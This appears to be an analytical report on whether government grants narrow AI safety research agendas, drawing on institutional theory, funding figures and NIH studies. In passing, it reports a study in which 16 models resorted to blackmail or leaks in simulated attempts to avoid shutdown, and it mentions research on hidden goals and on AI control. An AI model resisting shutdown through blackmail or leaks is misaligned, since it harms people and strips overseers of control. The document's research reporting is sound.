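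But conflicting demands only produce diversity if labs resolve them differently. If every university group has to satisfy the same assessors and ministry, they may all arrive at the same compromise, such as one applied project for the ministry and one theoretical paper for the assessors. Boxenbaum and Jonsson raise the possibility that organisations come to reflect all the pressures on them, including the contradictory ones.

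Two theses suggest that responses to institutional pressures vary, within limits. Nausedaite (2016) interviewed academics and managers at UK universities and found that everyday practice followed institutional demands closely in some cases and only superficially in others. She sorted academics into operationalisers, mediators and opposers. Overmeyer (2026) studied how universities organise themselves when they compete on several fronts, and found no single best way. Some align with outside criteria, some choose which competitions to enter, and some help create them. A simple reading of institutional theory would predict one pattern, so finding three shows some variety, though far less than if every university responded differently. These patterns also describe how universities act as organisations rather than what their scientists study.

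### Paying for different bets

A ministry that fears backing one wrong approach can also keep labs' research agendas diverse by paying for several approaches at once. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the classic argument for spreading research effort in this way in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He asked how a scientific community should divide its effort among rival methods, and whether scientists left to themselves would divide it that way.

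An invented example shows the reasoning. Ten labs can work on approach A, which looks better, or approach B. If all ten choose A, it has a 60 per cent chance of success. If only seven do, A's chance falls slightly, to 55 per cent, because the last few labs added little. The other three give B a 30 per cent chance. Assuming that the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

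1 − (0.45 × 0.70) = 0.685

or 68.5 per cent. The community does better by sending three labs to the approach that everyone agrees is less promising.

If every scientist chose the method most likely to be right, they would all choose A. Kitcher pointed out that wanting credit can lead to a better division of labour. If ten labs work on A, which has a 60 per cent chance of success, and each is equally likely to get the credit, each has a 6 per cent chance of getting it. If a single lab working on B would have a 15 per cent chance of success, the first lab to switch more than doubles its chance of credit. Competition for credit therefore spreads labs across both methods, though not necessarily in the best proportions. A funder can create the spread directly by awarding seven grants for A and three for B.

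Kitcher's model assumes that people know roughly how likely each method is to succeed. In AI safety they don't, but that is, if anything, another reason to try a range of methods.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because diversification helps only if the approaches can fail for different reasons. Suppose that A and B rely on the same premise, for example that researchers can read a model's intentions from its internal activations, and that B can only succeed if A does. Then the three labs on B add nothing, and the chance of success is A's 55 per cent. The community would have been better off leaving all ten labs on A.

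So a funder has to judge which approaches are really different, and there is no agreed way to do that. One programme officer might count probing a model's activations, altering them and breaking them down into interpretable features as three approaches. Another might count all three as a single approach, interpretability. Published maps of AI safety already differ on far broader categories than these. Two ministries could each claim a diverse portfolio under their own classifications while funding nearly the same projects as each other.

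A further argument for convergence is that a portfolio contains only the kinds of difference the funder recognises, so an approach that fits none of its categories won't get money from the programme. If several ministries consult the same experts about those categories, their portfolios will have the same gaps. A funder that supports ten approaches will also want to know which is doing best, which tempts it to impose a common test, as DARPA did in speech recognition. Researchers can then end up working on the same questions even if their methods stay diverse.

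A funder can avoid the problem by not choosing approaches. Powell lists "planned randomization" among the sources of heterogeneity, and his examples include decentralisation and "genius grants", which go to a person rather than a project. A ministry that funds ten researchers without assigning topics doesn't need a theory of how their approaches differ. DARPA funded AI in roughly this way in the 1960s, and its main grantees kept distinct agendas. However, a funder that chooses people can still choose people with similar training.

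## Whether the theory's predictions have held in other grant-funded organisations

Organisations can comply with outside pressure, pretend to comply or resist, and we can't tell from theory alone which they do most often. Researchers have studied this in hospitals, charities, companies and schools. On average, organisations under more pressure are slightly more alike, but the effect varies so much between settings that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

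### How large the effects are

Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, combined the results of 51 studies of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures. The studies cover subjects including takeover defences, quality certificates, written business plans and the names organisations choose. Heugens and Lander had to leave out most of the articles they found because those didn't report the correlations they needed.

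The studies measured coercive pressure by how much an organisation depended on others for vital resources, or by whether the law imposed a practice. They measured copying by how common a practice already was, which organisations used it, or how well it had worked for them. They measured normative pressure by formal training or professional networks, such as those formed by directors who sit on several boards. Heugens and Lander also distinguished similarity in policies (what organisations decide to do) from similarity in structures (how they are set up).

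| Pressure | Correlations | Mean (95% confidence interval) | Policies only | Structures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.09) | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Mimetic (copying) | 89 | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.11) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Normative | 39 | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.12) | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These correlations are small. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in another. Based on the overall mean correlations, each pressure accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how alike organisations are.

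Heugens and Lander nevertheless report strong support for copying and mixed support for the other two pressures. They call copying the strongest of the three, although normative pressure has a slightly higher mean in their results. Copying does stand out for its consistency. They estimate that 80 per cent of its true effects across different settings lie between 0.04 and 0.13, so the effect is nearly always positive and small. For coercive pressure, the range is −0.16 to 0.30, which means that in some settings the organisations under more pressure are less alike.

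The published version, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), concludes that the influence of social structure is weak. This is probably consistent with the "strong support" in 2007, which meant that the effect of copying was reliably above zero. "Weak" most likely describes the size of the effect, and a correlation of 0.09 can be both small and reliably above zero.

The pair changed their minds about whether conformity benefits organisations. In the working paper, they concluded that organisations that conform gain in reputation but not reliably in substance, such as stock market value, but in the published version they found gains in both. In the 2007 data, the mean correlation between conformity and benefits was 0.23, more than twice the figure for any of the pressures. If labs gain as much, they have a reason to conform even when nobody is pressing them. However, the correlation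 may also arise because other organisations copy successful ones.

The 14 coercive correlations that concern structures pull down the overall average for coercive pressure. They are close to zero and supply two thirds of the total coercive sample, and larger samples count for more in the average. For policies alone, coercive pressure has the highest mean correlation of the three pressures. Dependence on others for resources, the part of coercive pressure closest to grant dependence, has a mean correlation of 0.21 with likeness in policies and almost none with likeness in structures. The coercive account therefore does better than the overall average suggests, though the policy result varies widely between settings, with 80 per cent of the true effects between −0.10 and 0.55.

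One result supports the normative account more strongly. Staff credentials had a mean correlation of 0.31 with similarity in policies, but this average is based on only seven correlations, and its confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.53.

Studies that observed organisations at a single moment found larger effects than studies that followed them over time. The difference was about 0.11, more than the average effect of any of the pressures. Heugens and Lander suggest that organisations may converge in some periods and diverge in others. A simpler possible explanation is that the single-moment studies count similarities that existed from the start. The studies that followed organisations over time are better evidence about convergence, and they support the theory less.

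### Why copying dominates the evidence

Copying may look well supported partly because researchers study it more than the other two pressures. In 1999 the sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein criticised their colleagues for this imbalance. Heugens and Lander found the same imbalance years later, when copying accounted for 89 of the 184 correlations between a pressure and similarity.

Extra attention from researchers makes the average effect more precise without by itself making it look larger. This precision helps explain why the evidence for copying seemed so secure. But if researchers expect to find copying and journals prefer studies that find it, the average will also be too high. Heugens and Lander checked for this bias and found that 60 per cent of tests in published studies confirmed the theory, compared with 55 per cent in unpublished ones, but they had only four unpublished studies.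 They also found that effects were larger in more recently published studies, and suspect that unsupportive results became harder to publish as the theory became established.

A more serious problem is that about 97 per cent of the total sample for copying comes from studies that measured how common a practice already was. (Copying what had worked well for others had almost no correlation with likeness in policies.) An organisation that adopts a common practice may be copying others, or it may have the same good reason as everyone else, like the companies that left Arthur Andersen. Mizruchi and Fein's criticism therefore weakens the case for ranking copying first, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for the other pressures, which have fewer studies behind them.

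### Australian non-profits that depend on government

Most of the organisations in those studies don't depend on grants. Leiter (2005), in *Structural Isomorphism in Australian Non-profit Organizations*, tested the theory on non-profits, which more often do. He used a national survey from 2001 and 2002 that asked a random sample of people where they worked, then telephoned the person in charge of each workplace. This method avoids the gaps in official lists of organisations but favours large employers. The survey yielded 93 non-profits, including 18 in education, 14 in health care and 28 in community services.

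DiMaggio and Powell had recommended measuring similarity by how widely organisations vary. Leiter did this for ten characteristics and found surprisingly little similarity. Even within the middle half of the sample, the number of departments differed by up to six and the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive by up to 36. The share of ordinary workers employed full time ranged from none to all. The non-profits looked alike only in their job documents, with at least half having all seven that the survey asked about.

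Leiter then divided the non-profits into two groups in twelve ways, for example by whether they relied heavily on government, had unclear goals or employed highly educated managers. If the theory is right, the group under more pressure should vary less. He compared the groups on ten characteristics each time, making 120 comparisons, and in six of them the non-profits under more pressure were significantly more alike.

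He considers six significant results in the theory's favour exactly what chance would produce, because 120 tests at a 5 per cent threshold should yield six false alarms. That is slightly too harsh. The tests count differences in either direction, so chance should produce only about three that favour the theory. But his tables also contain four significant results in the opposite direction, where the group under more pressure was less alike, so the results as a whole give the theory little support.

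Among the twelve factors, the theory's predictions held best for government money. The 44 non-profits that received help from at least one government programme and had government as their largest source of revenue were significantly more alike than the rest in their number of different jobs relative to staff, number of management levels and number of written job documents. After Leiter allowed for size, age and spare resources, government money still accounted for two of the four remaining significant results. This fits the coercive account, because Australian government contracts often prescribed employment conditions and sometimes the make-up of a non-profit's board. But on five of the ten characteristics, the government-dependent group varied slightly more than the rest, contrary to the theory. None of the ten concerns the services these organisations provided.

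A sample of 93 could easily miss a small effect. A study needs roughly 1,600 organisations to detect a correlation of 0.07 reliably, though this figure doesn't apply directly to Leiter's study because he compared variation rather than calculating correlations. His results are compatible with the small average effects in the meta-analysis, but they count against the idea that dependence on government makes organisations alike in general.

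Leiter criticises Frumkin and Galaskiewicz's (2004) study of American companies, non-profits and government bodies for comparing averages instead of variation. For example, if five labs devoted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of their projects to testing models, and a grant programme raised each lab's share by 20 points, the average would rise from 30 to 50 per cent, but the labs would differ from each other exactly as much as before. Comparing averages can therefore show whether government bodies are becoming more like companies, but not whether government bodies are becoming more like each other.

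### Which organisations to compare

Leiter's preferred explanation for his result is that non-profits may not form an organisational field. A hospital and a museum may have the same tax status, but they answer to different regulators, buy from different suppliers and hire from different professions. He cites the historian Peter Dobkin Hall, who traced the idea of a single non-profit sector to the 1950s, when large American foundations promoted it to defend themselves against political attack. If the category is mostly a label, there is little reason to expect its members to influence one another.

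Australian organisations look more alike when they are compared by industry. The similarity is clearest in health care, where it holds across non-profits, companies and government organisations. The theory would therefore have seemed to work in a study of health care providers alone and to fail in a study of non-profits alone.

The health care result is still weak evidence for institutional pressure. Hospitals have to treat patients around the clock with similar equipment, which would make them alike even if nobody required them to be. Dependence on the same insurers and drug suppliers may also contribute, as may the norms of the nursing profession, but researchers can't separate these causes from the demands of the work by looking at similarity alone.

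Leiter warns against defending the theory by redrawing the field until its members look similar. He recommends choosing the field by where dependence, uncertainty and professional ties are greatest. Even frequent contact between organisations may be a poor guide to where the field lies. Leiter describes an earlier study in which Christine Oliver found that social service organisations that dealt with each other were less alike than those that didn't, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

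The choice of which organisations to compare could also decide the answer in AI safety. Someone who compares every lab that uses the word "safety" will find theorists, software testers and fairness researchers, and may wrongly conclude that funding has no effect. Interpretability groups would look very similar to each other, but much of that similarity would come from choosing them by topic. Grantees of one programme are also likely to be alike from the start because of how they were selected. It would be safer to choose the labs by something other than topic, such as who works with whom, before measuring how similar they are. The comparison should also include labs that never received a grant.

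### From policies and structures to research topics

None of the 51 studies in the meta-analysis appears to examine which questions scientists choose to study. A research agenda is a decision about what to do, so it is closer to a policy than to a structure. The correlation of 0.21 between dependence and similarity in policies at most makes an effect on agendas plausible, and it is not an estimate of the effect in labs.

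Many of the policies in these studies were ready-made. A company loses nothing by adopting the same quality certificate as its rivals, whereas a lab that repeats another lab's experiment has less to publish. Organisations can also adopt a policy on paper without changing what they do, which is known as decoupling, and a study that records only adoption will count them as alike. Both problems suggest that the figure for policies is too high for research topics. However, a funder can specify a research project in far more detail than a law specifies a personnel policy, which suggests that the figure is too low.

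Case studies show more about what organisations work on. Leiter describes a 1993 study by Morrill and McKee of a community mediation service that depended desperately on local government for money. The service concentrated on taking cases from the courts and meeting the courts' standards for training and certification, and it neglected voluntary cases and innovative methods. Dependence seems to have changed what the service did as well as how it was run. An AI safety lab in the same position might drop projects its funder hadn't asked for.

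Drug treatment organisations in a 1991 study by Peyrot, by contrast, appeared to each outside body to conform but carried on as before, because nobody monitored their actual practices. The courts that sent cases to the mediation service were probably harder to fool, since they could see what happened to those cases. These are single studies of very different services, but they fit the expectation that a funder changes the work when it can check it.

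Having many funders doesn't necessarily protect an organisation's independence. Bielefeld (1992) found that, among Minneapolis charities that cared about community opinion, those more dependent on many funders were more likely to model themselves on non-profits they considered successful. A lab that adds funders to escape one ministry's preferences could likewise end up imitating labs it considers successful, because it would need a project that all its funders recognised as good.

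The Minneapolis case also shows why it is hard to tell which pressure makes organisations more alike, since dependence on funders led to copying. In southeast Michigan, strategic planning spread among non-profits in the 1980s because funders required it, consultants promoted it and managers used it to appear competent, according to a study by Mulhare that Leiter cites. A researcher who measured only dependence on funders would have attributed the whole spread to coercion.

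## How much of AI safety research governments pay for, and what other funders support

Governments have little power over labs that don't need their money, so the coercive account depends partly on how much government funding labs get and how easily they could replace it. It also matters who would pay for AI safety research if governments didn't. If companies and private donors already draw labs toward a few topics, public grants could make the field more varied even when they come with conditions.

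### Grants to labs and budgets for government institutes

Governments pay for AI safety research by giving grants to outside labs and by employing researchers themselves. Only the grants make outside labs dependent on government, so adding the two together overstates that dependence.

In the UK, the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI) gets a large share of the money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and can mobilise over £15 million in grants, but it isn't clear whether the grants come out of the same budget.

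The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant programmes. One awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million in total at most, to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on (AI Security Institute, *Strengthening AI Resilience*). In March 2025 the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, also with a limit of £200,000 per project (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025) and has since grown to over £27 million, partly through private contributions.

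The Challenge Fund's rules gave priority to innovations that wouldn't happen without the grant (DSIT, 2025). This is a sensible way to avoid paying for research that would go ahead anyway, but it also favours researchers who have no other backer and so are in the weakest position to bargain.

Figures for other countries are harder to find. The table below combines the British figures with those from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG, and from a privately compiled dataset on the field's history and funding that runs to June 2026. Multi-year sums appear under their first year. A dash means there is no separate figure.

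| Country | Year | Government institute | Grants to outside labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2023 | £100m for the taskforce that became UK AISI | – |
| UK | 2024 | – | £59m, ARIA's Safeguarded AI; up to £4m, systemic safety grants |
| UK | 2025/26 | £66m | £5m, Challenge Fund; over £27m, Alignment Project (partly private) |
| UK | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | – |
| US | 2023 | – | $20m, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
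| US | 2024 | $10m | $10m, DARPA's GARD |
| Canada | 2024 | C$50m over five years | – |
| Australia | 2025 | A$29.9m over four years | – |
| EU | 2024 | €46.5m to set up the AI Office | – |
| Singapore | 2022 | S$50m to set up the centre that became its institute | – |

ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and GARD was a programme on defending machine learning systems against attempts to fool them. The table is incomplete because it omits China and because CFG describes the funding of the Japanese and French institutes as unclear. The EU's AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so much of its €46.5 million probably didn't go to research. The dataset attributes only €9 million to the office.

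Governments may also not provide funding that researchers expected. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer of 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. A group that had planned around the second round would have needed another funder. The institute's own budget will drop by 9 per cent after 2025/26 and then stay flat, so inflation will further reduce its real value. ARIA's budget, by contrast, will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2029/30, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, but it has to cover fields ranging from robotics to AI safety.

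### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

According to the dataset, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If that were true of grants to labs, governments would be in a strong position to influence the labs' research.

The dataset contains $764 million in itemised grants. Governments gave $339 million, charities and private donors $415 million, and a fund backed by AI companies $9 million. Even on these figures, governments have given less in total than philanthropy. But they have given more than the largest single donor, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), and since 2023 they may well have committed more per year than all philanthropic donors combined.

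The more serious problem is that the dataset counts institute budgets as grants. The largest government entry is $159 million for UK AISI, and $125 million of that is the £100 million taskforce budget. The Canadian, Australian, American and European entries are also institute budgets. A fairer figure for government funding of outside labs excludes these budgets, OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project (reported in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), and the $5 million that Open Philanthropy put toward the NSF programme. It also includes UK AISI's two smaller grant programmes, which the dataset omits.

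| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Government money in the dataset | 339 |
| Institute budgets | −201 |
| Private money in public programmes | −12 |
| UK AISI's two smaller programmes | +11 |
| Public grants to outside labs | 137 |

This estimate could be too high or too low. Other companies and donors have paid into the Alignment Project, and some of the sums are announced budgets that the funder may not have spent. But the Canadian and Australian institutes may pass some of their budgets on to outside researchers.

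Two donors alone gave more than $137 million over roughly the same period. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, gave $101 million between 2023 and 2025, and Open Philanthropy gave about $74 million to AI safety in 2023 and 2024. The dataset counts all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants as AI safety, which may be an overcount, but the two donors' total would still exceed $137 million if only 65 per cent of those grants qualified. Governments therefore don't seem to have overtaken philanthropy in funding outside labs.

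Governments are more important than the dataset suggests if institutes are counted. UK AISI's allocations from 2025/26 to 2029/30 total £306 million, three times the taskforce budget. The state has become a big employer of AI safety researchers but remains a moderate funder of research done elsewhere. An institute can still influence other labs without coercing them through grants, by publishing agendas and software or by hiring their staff.

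The same accounting makes the totals by topic misleading. The dataset lists no grants for evaluations, which are tests of what models can do, before 2024 and $97 million from then on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Of this, $76 million is the budgets of the Canadian, Australian, American and European institutes, and the other $21 million came from philanthropies and the companies' fund. The figures therefore include no public grants to outside labs for evaluations, and they don't show that governments have pulled labs into testing. Governments may still have paid outside labs for some evaluations through contracts or under another heading.

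The dataset also lists 24 new organisations for 2024, a record, and 7 for 2025, which suggests that a field with a few big funders need not shrink into a few similar labs. Many of the new organisations have between one and five staff and specialise in a single topic. But the number of organisations is a poor measure of variety. At least six of the new ones work on interpretability, so they may resemble each other more than the older labs did.

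The compiler warns that the event counts partly reflect how thoroughly each year was searched, and recent years got much more attention, so the drop from 24 to 7 and the earlier rise could both be exaggerated. The dataset also mixes different kinds of money, and the compiler presents the explanations for trends as interpretation. The dataset has no separate field for who received each grant, so nobody can use it to work out how much any lab depends on government funding.

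### How dependent a lab can be

No one seems to have publicly compiled AI safety labs' income by source. But the dataset's notes mention enough grants to one non-profit, Redwood Research, to show how the calculation would work.

In 2022 Redwood received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy's share was

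10.7 ÷ (10.7 + 6.6) = 0.62

or 62 per cent of these grants. Both donors had close ties to effective altruism. If they also wanted the same research, Redwood's grant dependence was 100 per cent, because several funders with the same preferences count as one. FTX collapsed that November, and in 2023 the only recorded grant was $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

Suppose that Redwood had also won £1 million in 2023, the most the Alignment Project offers, and spent it all that year. At the dataset's exchange rate this is $1.25 million, so the government's share would have been

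1.25 ÷ (5.3 + 1.25) = 0.19

or 19 per cent. Redwood may have had other income, in which case all these percentages are too high. A government that supplied 19 per cent could probably influence one project, but it would have trouble redirecting the whole organisation against the wishes of its main donor.

Smaller labs are more exposed to pressure from public funders. A three-person organisation that costs £400,000 a year to run would get half its budget from a £200,000 Challenge Fund grant. Most of the organisations founded in 2024 are about this size, so any coercion through public grants is most likely to be happening among them.

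A lab may have fewer places to apply than there are funders, and if one turns it down, its protection is the number of other people who could still approve its funding. The AI Security Institute names more than a dozen backers of the Alignment Project, including governments, companies and charities, but applicants deal with a single programme. Coefficient Giving has reorganised itself into 13 themed funds, which may or may not make their decisions independently.

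The Simpson index gives a rough measure of how widely funding is spread if it treats each funder as a topic and uses its share of the money. The index is 0.69 for the dataset's philanthropic grants, where Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied 77 per cent of the money. It is 0.61 for the $137 million in public grants, over half of which came from ARIA, so public funding is slightly more concentrated. The index for the two combined is 0.80, the same as if five funders had each paid a fifth, while philanthropy alone is equivalent to about three equal funders.

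On this measure, public money has made labs less dependent on any one funder. This weakens the coercive account for the field as a whole, even if some small labs now rely heavily on one ministry. The calculation assumes that funders choose independently, but UK AISI has hired many people from the community that the large donors built, so its preferences may overlap with theirs more than the index implies. The philanthropic total also still includes FTX, which can no longer fund anyone.

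Governments also fund AI safety research outside dedicated safety programmes. A professor may work on robustness with an ordinary science grant that never mentions AI safety. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) collected the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mostly to study the influence of companies. Public bodies and non-profits had funded 51 per cent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, and companies 10 per cent. The remaining papers named no funder. These results cover AI in general and combine public bodies with non-profits, but they suggest that counting only safety programmes misses a lot of public support.

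Ordinary science funding also comes from many places. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme was the most common funder in the papers and their surrounding citations, but it made up only 3 per cent of mentions. The British and German research councils followed at 1.8 per cent each. A safety researcher who can get this sort of grant has more funders to choose from than one whose work only a specialised programme would support. University groups are therefore probably freer than non-profits that work on problems such as how to contain an uncooperative AI system.

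### What companies fund on their own

Companies can pay for safety research from their own revenue, so their publications show what gets done without grants. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) analysed the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the best-fitting of 11 categories.

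| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Two approaches account for 50 of the 80 papers. The most common one, improving how models learn from human feedback, also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues think that companies have three commercial reasons to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. They identified three approaches that companies had neglected and had little reason to take up later:

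- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault such as deceptiveness in order to study it
- multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact
- safety by design, which tries to build systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs

They suggested that progress on these might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society. This is the best argument that public money can make research agendas more varied, because governments could fund approaches that companies have no commercial reason to pursue.

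The prediction seems to have been wrong about model organisms. In March 2025, Anthropic published a test in which researchers had to uncover a goal hidden in a model, and in June it reported on 16 models that resorted to blackmail or leaks in simulated attempts to avoid a shutdown. The June study tested existing models rather than building a faulty one, but it also demonstrated worrying behaviour. Companies evidently had reasons to do this research that an analysis of commercial incentives missed. One may be the values of their staff and leaders, which Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out.

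Safety by design is a better example of public money filling a gap. ARIA set up its £59 million programme to work on mathematical guarantees of safety, an area where the three companies had published 2 papers in 31 months. Public money can add an approach to the field in this way, but the programme may also make the labs it funds more like each other.

The absence of papers on control is also informative. Open Philanthropy had been funding Redwood since 2021, and by 2023 Redwood had a research agenda on control, which means keeping untrusted AI systems from doing harm. UK AISI later helped to spread this approach by releasing ControlArena, its software for control research. If more labs now work on control, government support is only part of the reason.

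Interpretability research grew with little help from dedicated grants of any kind. The dataset's keyword search found 69 preprints on the subject in 2021 and 657 in 2025, but only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. General grants to organisations probably paid for more of this work, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Still, the topic is popular, and many labs would almost certainly have pursued it without public money.

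The company figures from Delaney and colleagues cover only published papers, and firms may keep back work that would help competitors or attackers. Some papers are also relevant to more than one approach, so a different choice of categories could make the companies look broader. The figures end in July 2024, a long time ago for this field.

### Whether the source of money goes with narrower research

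Company and public funding differ less in how much they narrow or broaden research than one might assume, though the evidence comes from AI in general rather than AI safety.

Klinger and colleagues compared the diversity of papers that involved companies with that of papers that didn't. They drew 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so that the larger group wouldn't look more diverse just because of its size. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of their measures. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, while other institutions did relatively more work on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning.

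The gap was much less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual companies, universities and other institutions with at least 75 papers each, adjusting for the year and the number of papers. In the simplest version of this analysis, companies were clearly narrower on only two of the nine measures. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. The estimates for single organisations are imprecise, but they fit the normative account, in which elite labs are alike because they share training and standards.

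The timing also doesn't fit the simple explanation that companies made AI research less diverse. Diversity rose strongly after 2012, just as companies were becoming more involved, and didn't level off until 2017. Klinger and colleagues note that diversity could level off even if individual organisations were broadening their research, as the two labs did in the earlier example.

Gnewuch and colleagues found that company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers at a rate 2 percentage points above the average for papers of all three funding types. The equivalent difference was larger for papers with public or non-profit funding, and for papers with no funder. Company-funded work was therefore the least insular of the three on this measure, although the study's title mentions greater insularity for company-funded work.

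Gnewuch and colleagues' count of the fields that papers cite points slightly the other way, with company-funded research the narrowest. The ten most-cited fields received 77 per cent of citations from company-funded papers, 75 per cent from papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 per cent from unfunded ones. They suggest that public agencies may create connected communities of their own through targeted programmes and review. Their citation data stop in 2022, before governments became large funders of AI safety, so the data can't be used to test whether the newer programmes have done this.

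The form of support may matter as much as who provides it. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 scientific papers that cite large AI models. Papers with only public funding were 5 percentage points more likely than papers that named no funder to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Papers with only private funding showed no such difference. Papers whose authors had received cloud credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open-weight models, after allowing for the type of funder. Credits can only be used on the provider's platform, whereas a donated processor can run any model. This restriction could determine which questions an interpretability group studies, because the group can't examine the inside of a model that it can only reach through a company's interface.

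The result for credits fell to 1.1 points and lost statistical significance when Trišović and Sivaloganathan restricted the analysis to papers with complete information on countries. They also stress that their results are associations, since researchers who prefer open models may be the ones who win public grants.

None of these studies isolates the effect of government money. Gnewuch and colleagues group governments with charities, while Trišović and Sivaloganathan group charities with companies. In the second study, the source of funding explained only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the variation in whether researchers used a model, built on it or chose an open one. Differences within each group of funders, or among the researchers they support, must explain far more.

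## Whether grants change researchers' topics or select researchers who already fit

Suppose 100 theorists and 100 experimenters apply to a grant programme, and the funder picks 5 theorists and 20 experimenters. Experimenters were half of the applicants but are 80 per cent of the grantees. This difference is due to selection, because nobody has changed topic. The funder could have reached the same result through redirection, by funding 15 theorists and 10 experimenters on terms that led 10 of the theorists to switch to experiments.

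| Theorists / experimenters | Selection | Redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants before | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Who gets the grants | 5 / 20 | 15 / 10 |
| What the grantees then work on | 5 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
| What all 200 applicants then work on | 100 / 100 | 90 / 110 |

Grantees' topics can look the same whether grants changed them or selected researchers who already fit, so telling the two apart requires following rejected applicants too. The difference matters because if grants redirected researchers, the field has lost ten theoretical agendas, whereas under selection the rejected theorists can continue their work if someone else funds them.

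Researchers also select themselves. If theorists read the call for proposals and decide not to apply, the grantees will mostly be experimenters, even if the funder chooses fairly among the applicants.

### What it costs to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get a researcher to change topics. Myers studied the NIH, the largest funder of biomedical research, which pays for many projects that scientists propose themselves but also issues calls for proposals on specific topics. Each call he studied set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

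NIH staff told Myers that the agency issues these calls because members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases and because it wants to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which it has no active grants. So a targeted call can make a funder's portfolio more varied even as it draws the scientists who answer it toward one topic.

To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of a call with the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, by adding up the topics they share:

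Sim(a, b) = Σ wⱼ(a) × wⱼ(b), where wⱼ(x) = λⱼ(x) × √(1/fⱼ)

Here λⱼ(x) reflects how often topic j comes up in document x, and fⱼ is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Both documents' weights contain √(1/fⱼ), so a shared topic counts in proportion to 1/fⱼ. If two documents each mention "virus" and "Zika" equally often, and "Zika" is a hundred times rarer in the literature, then "Zika" adds a hundred times as much to the score. The score is based on words, so it can miss a change of method that doesn't change the vocabulary.

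Myers then looked at who applied. His data pair potential applicants with calls, giving more than 20 million pairs, and the scientist applied in only about one in 1,800. He estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with the call's similarity to the scientist's past work, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist would expect. Comparing the two effects shows how much money scientists need to change topics. If an extra $1 million attracts as many applicants as moving the topic a certain distance closer to their past work, then scientists need an extra $1 million to move that distance.

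Getting scientists to change topics took a lot of money. A one standard deviation increase in the similarity between a scientist's work and the grant's topic raised the chance of applying about three to nine times as much as a one standard deviation increase in money, depending on the version of the model. According to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

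That is a small move. In Myers's example, a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be unusually close to that work, and a project on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as close as a typical next project. The fourfold increase would make the team indifferent between the two projects.

Myers (2019) reports in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change what they study by 30 per cent. None of the NIH's common grants is that large.

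Some of this price may reflect the topics themselves rather than the difficulty of switching. If the NIH used its calls to fill gaps that scientists had left because they found the work unappealing, it would have had to pay extra even if switching were easy. The scientists could also enter the NIH's open competitions with projects of their own. A researcher whose only possible funder has issued a targeted call might switch topics for much less money.

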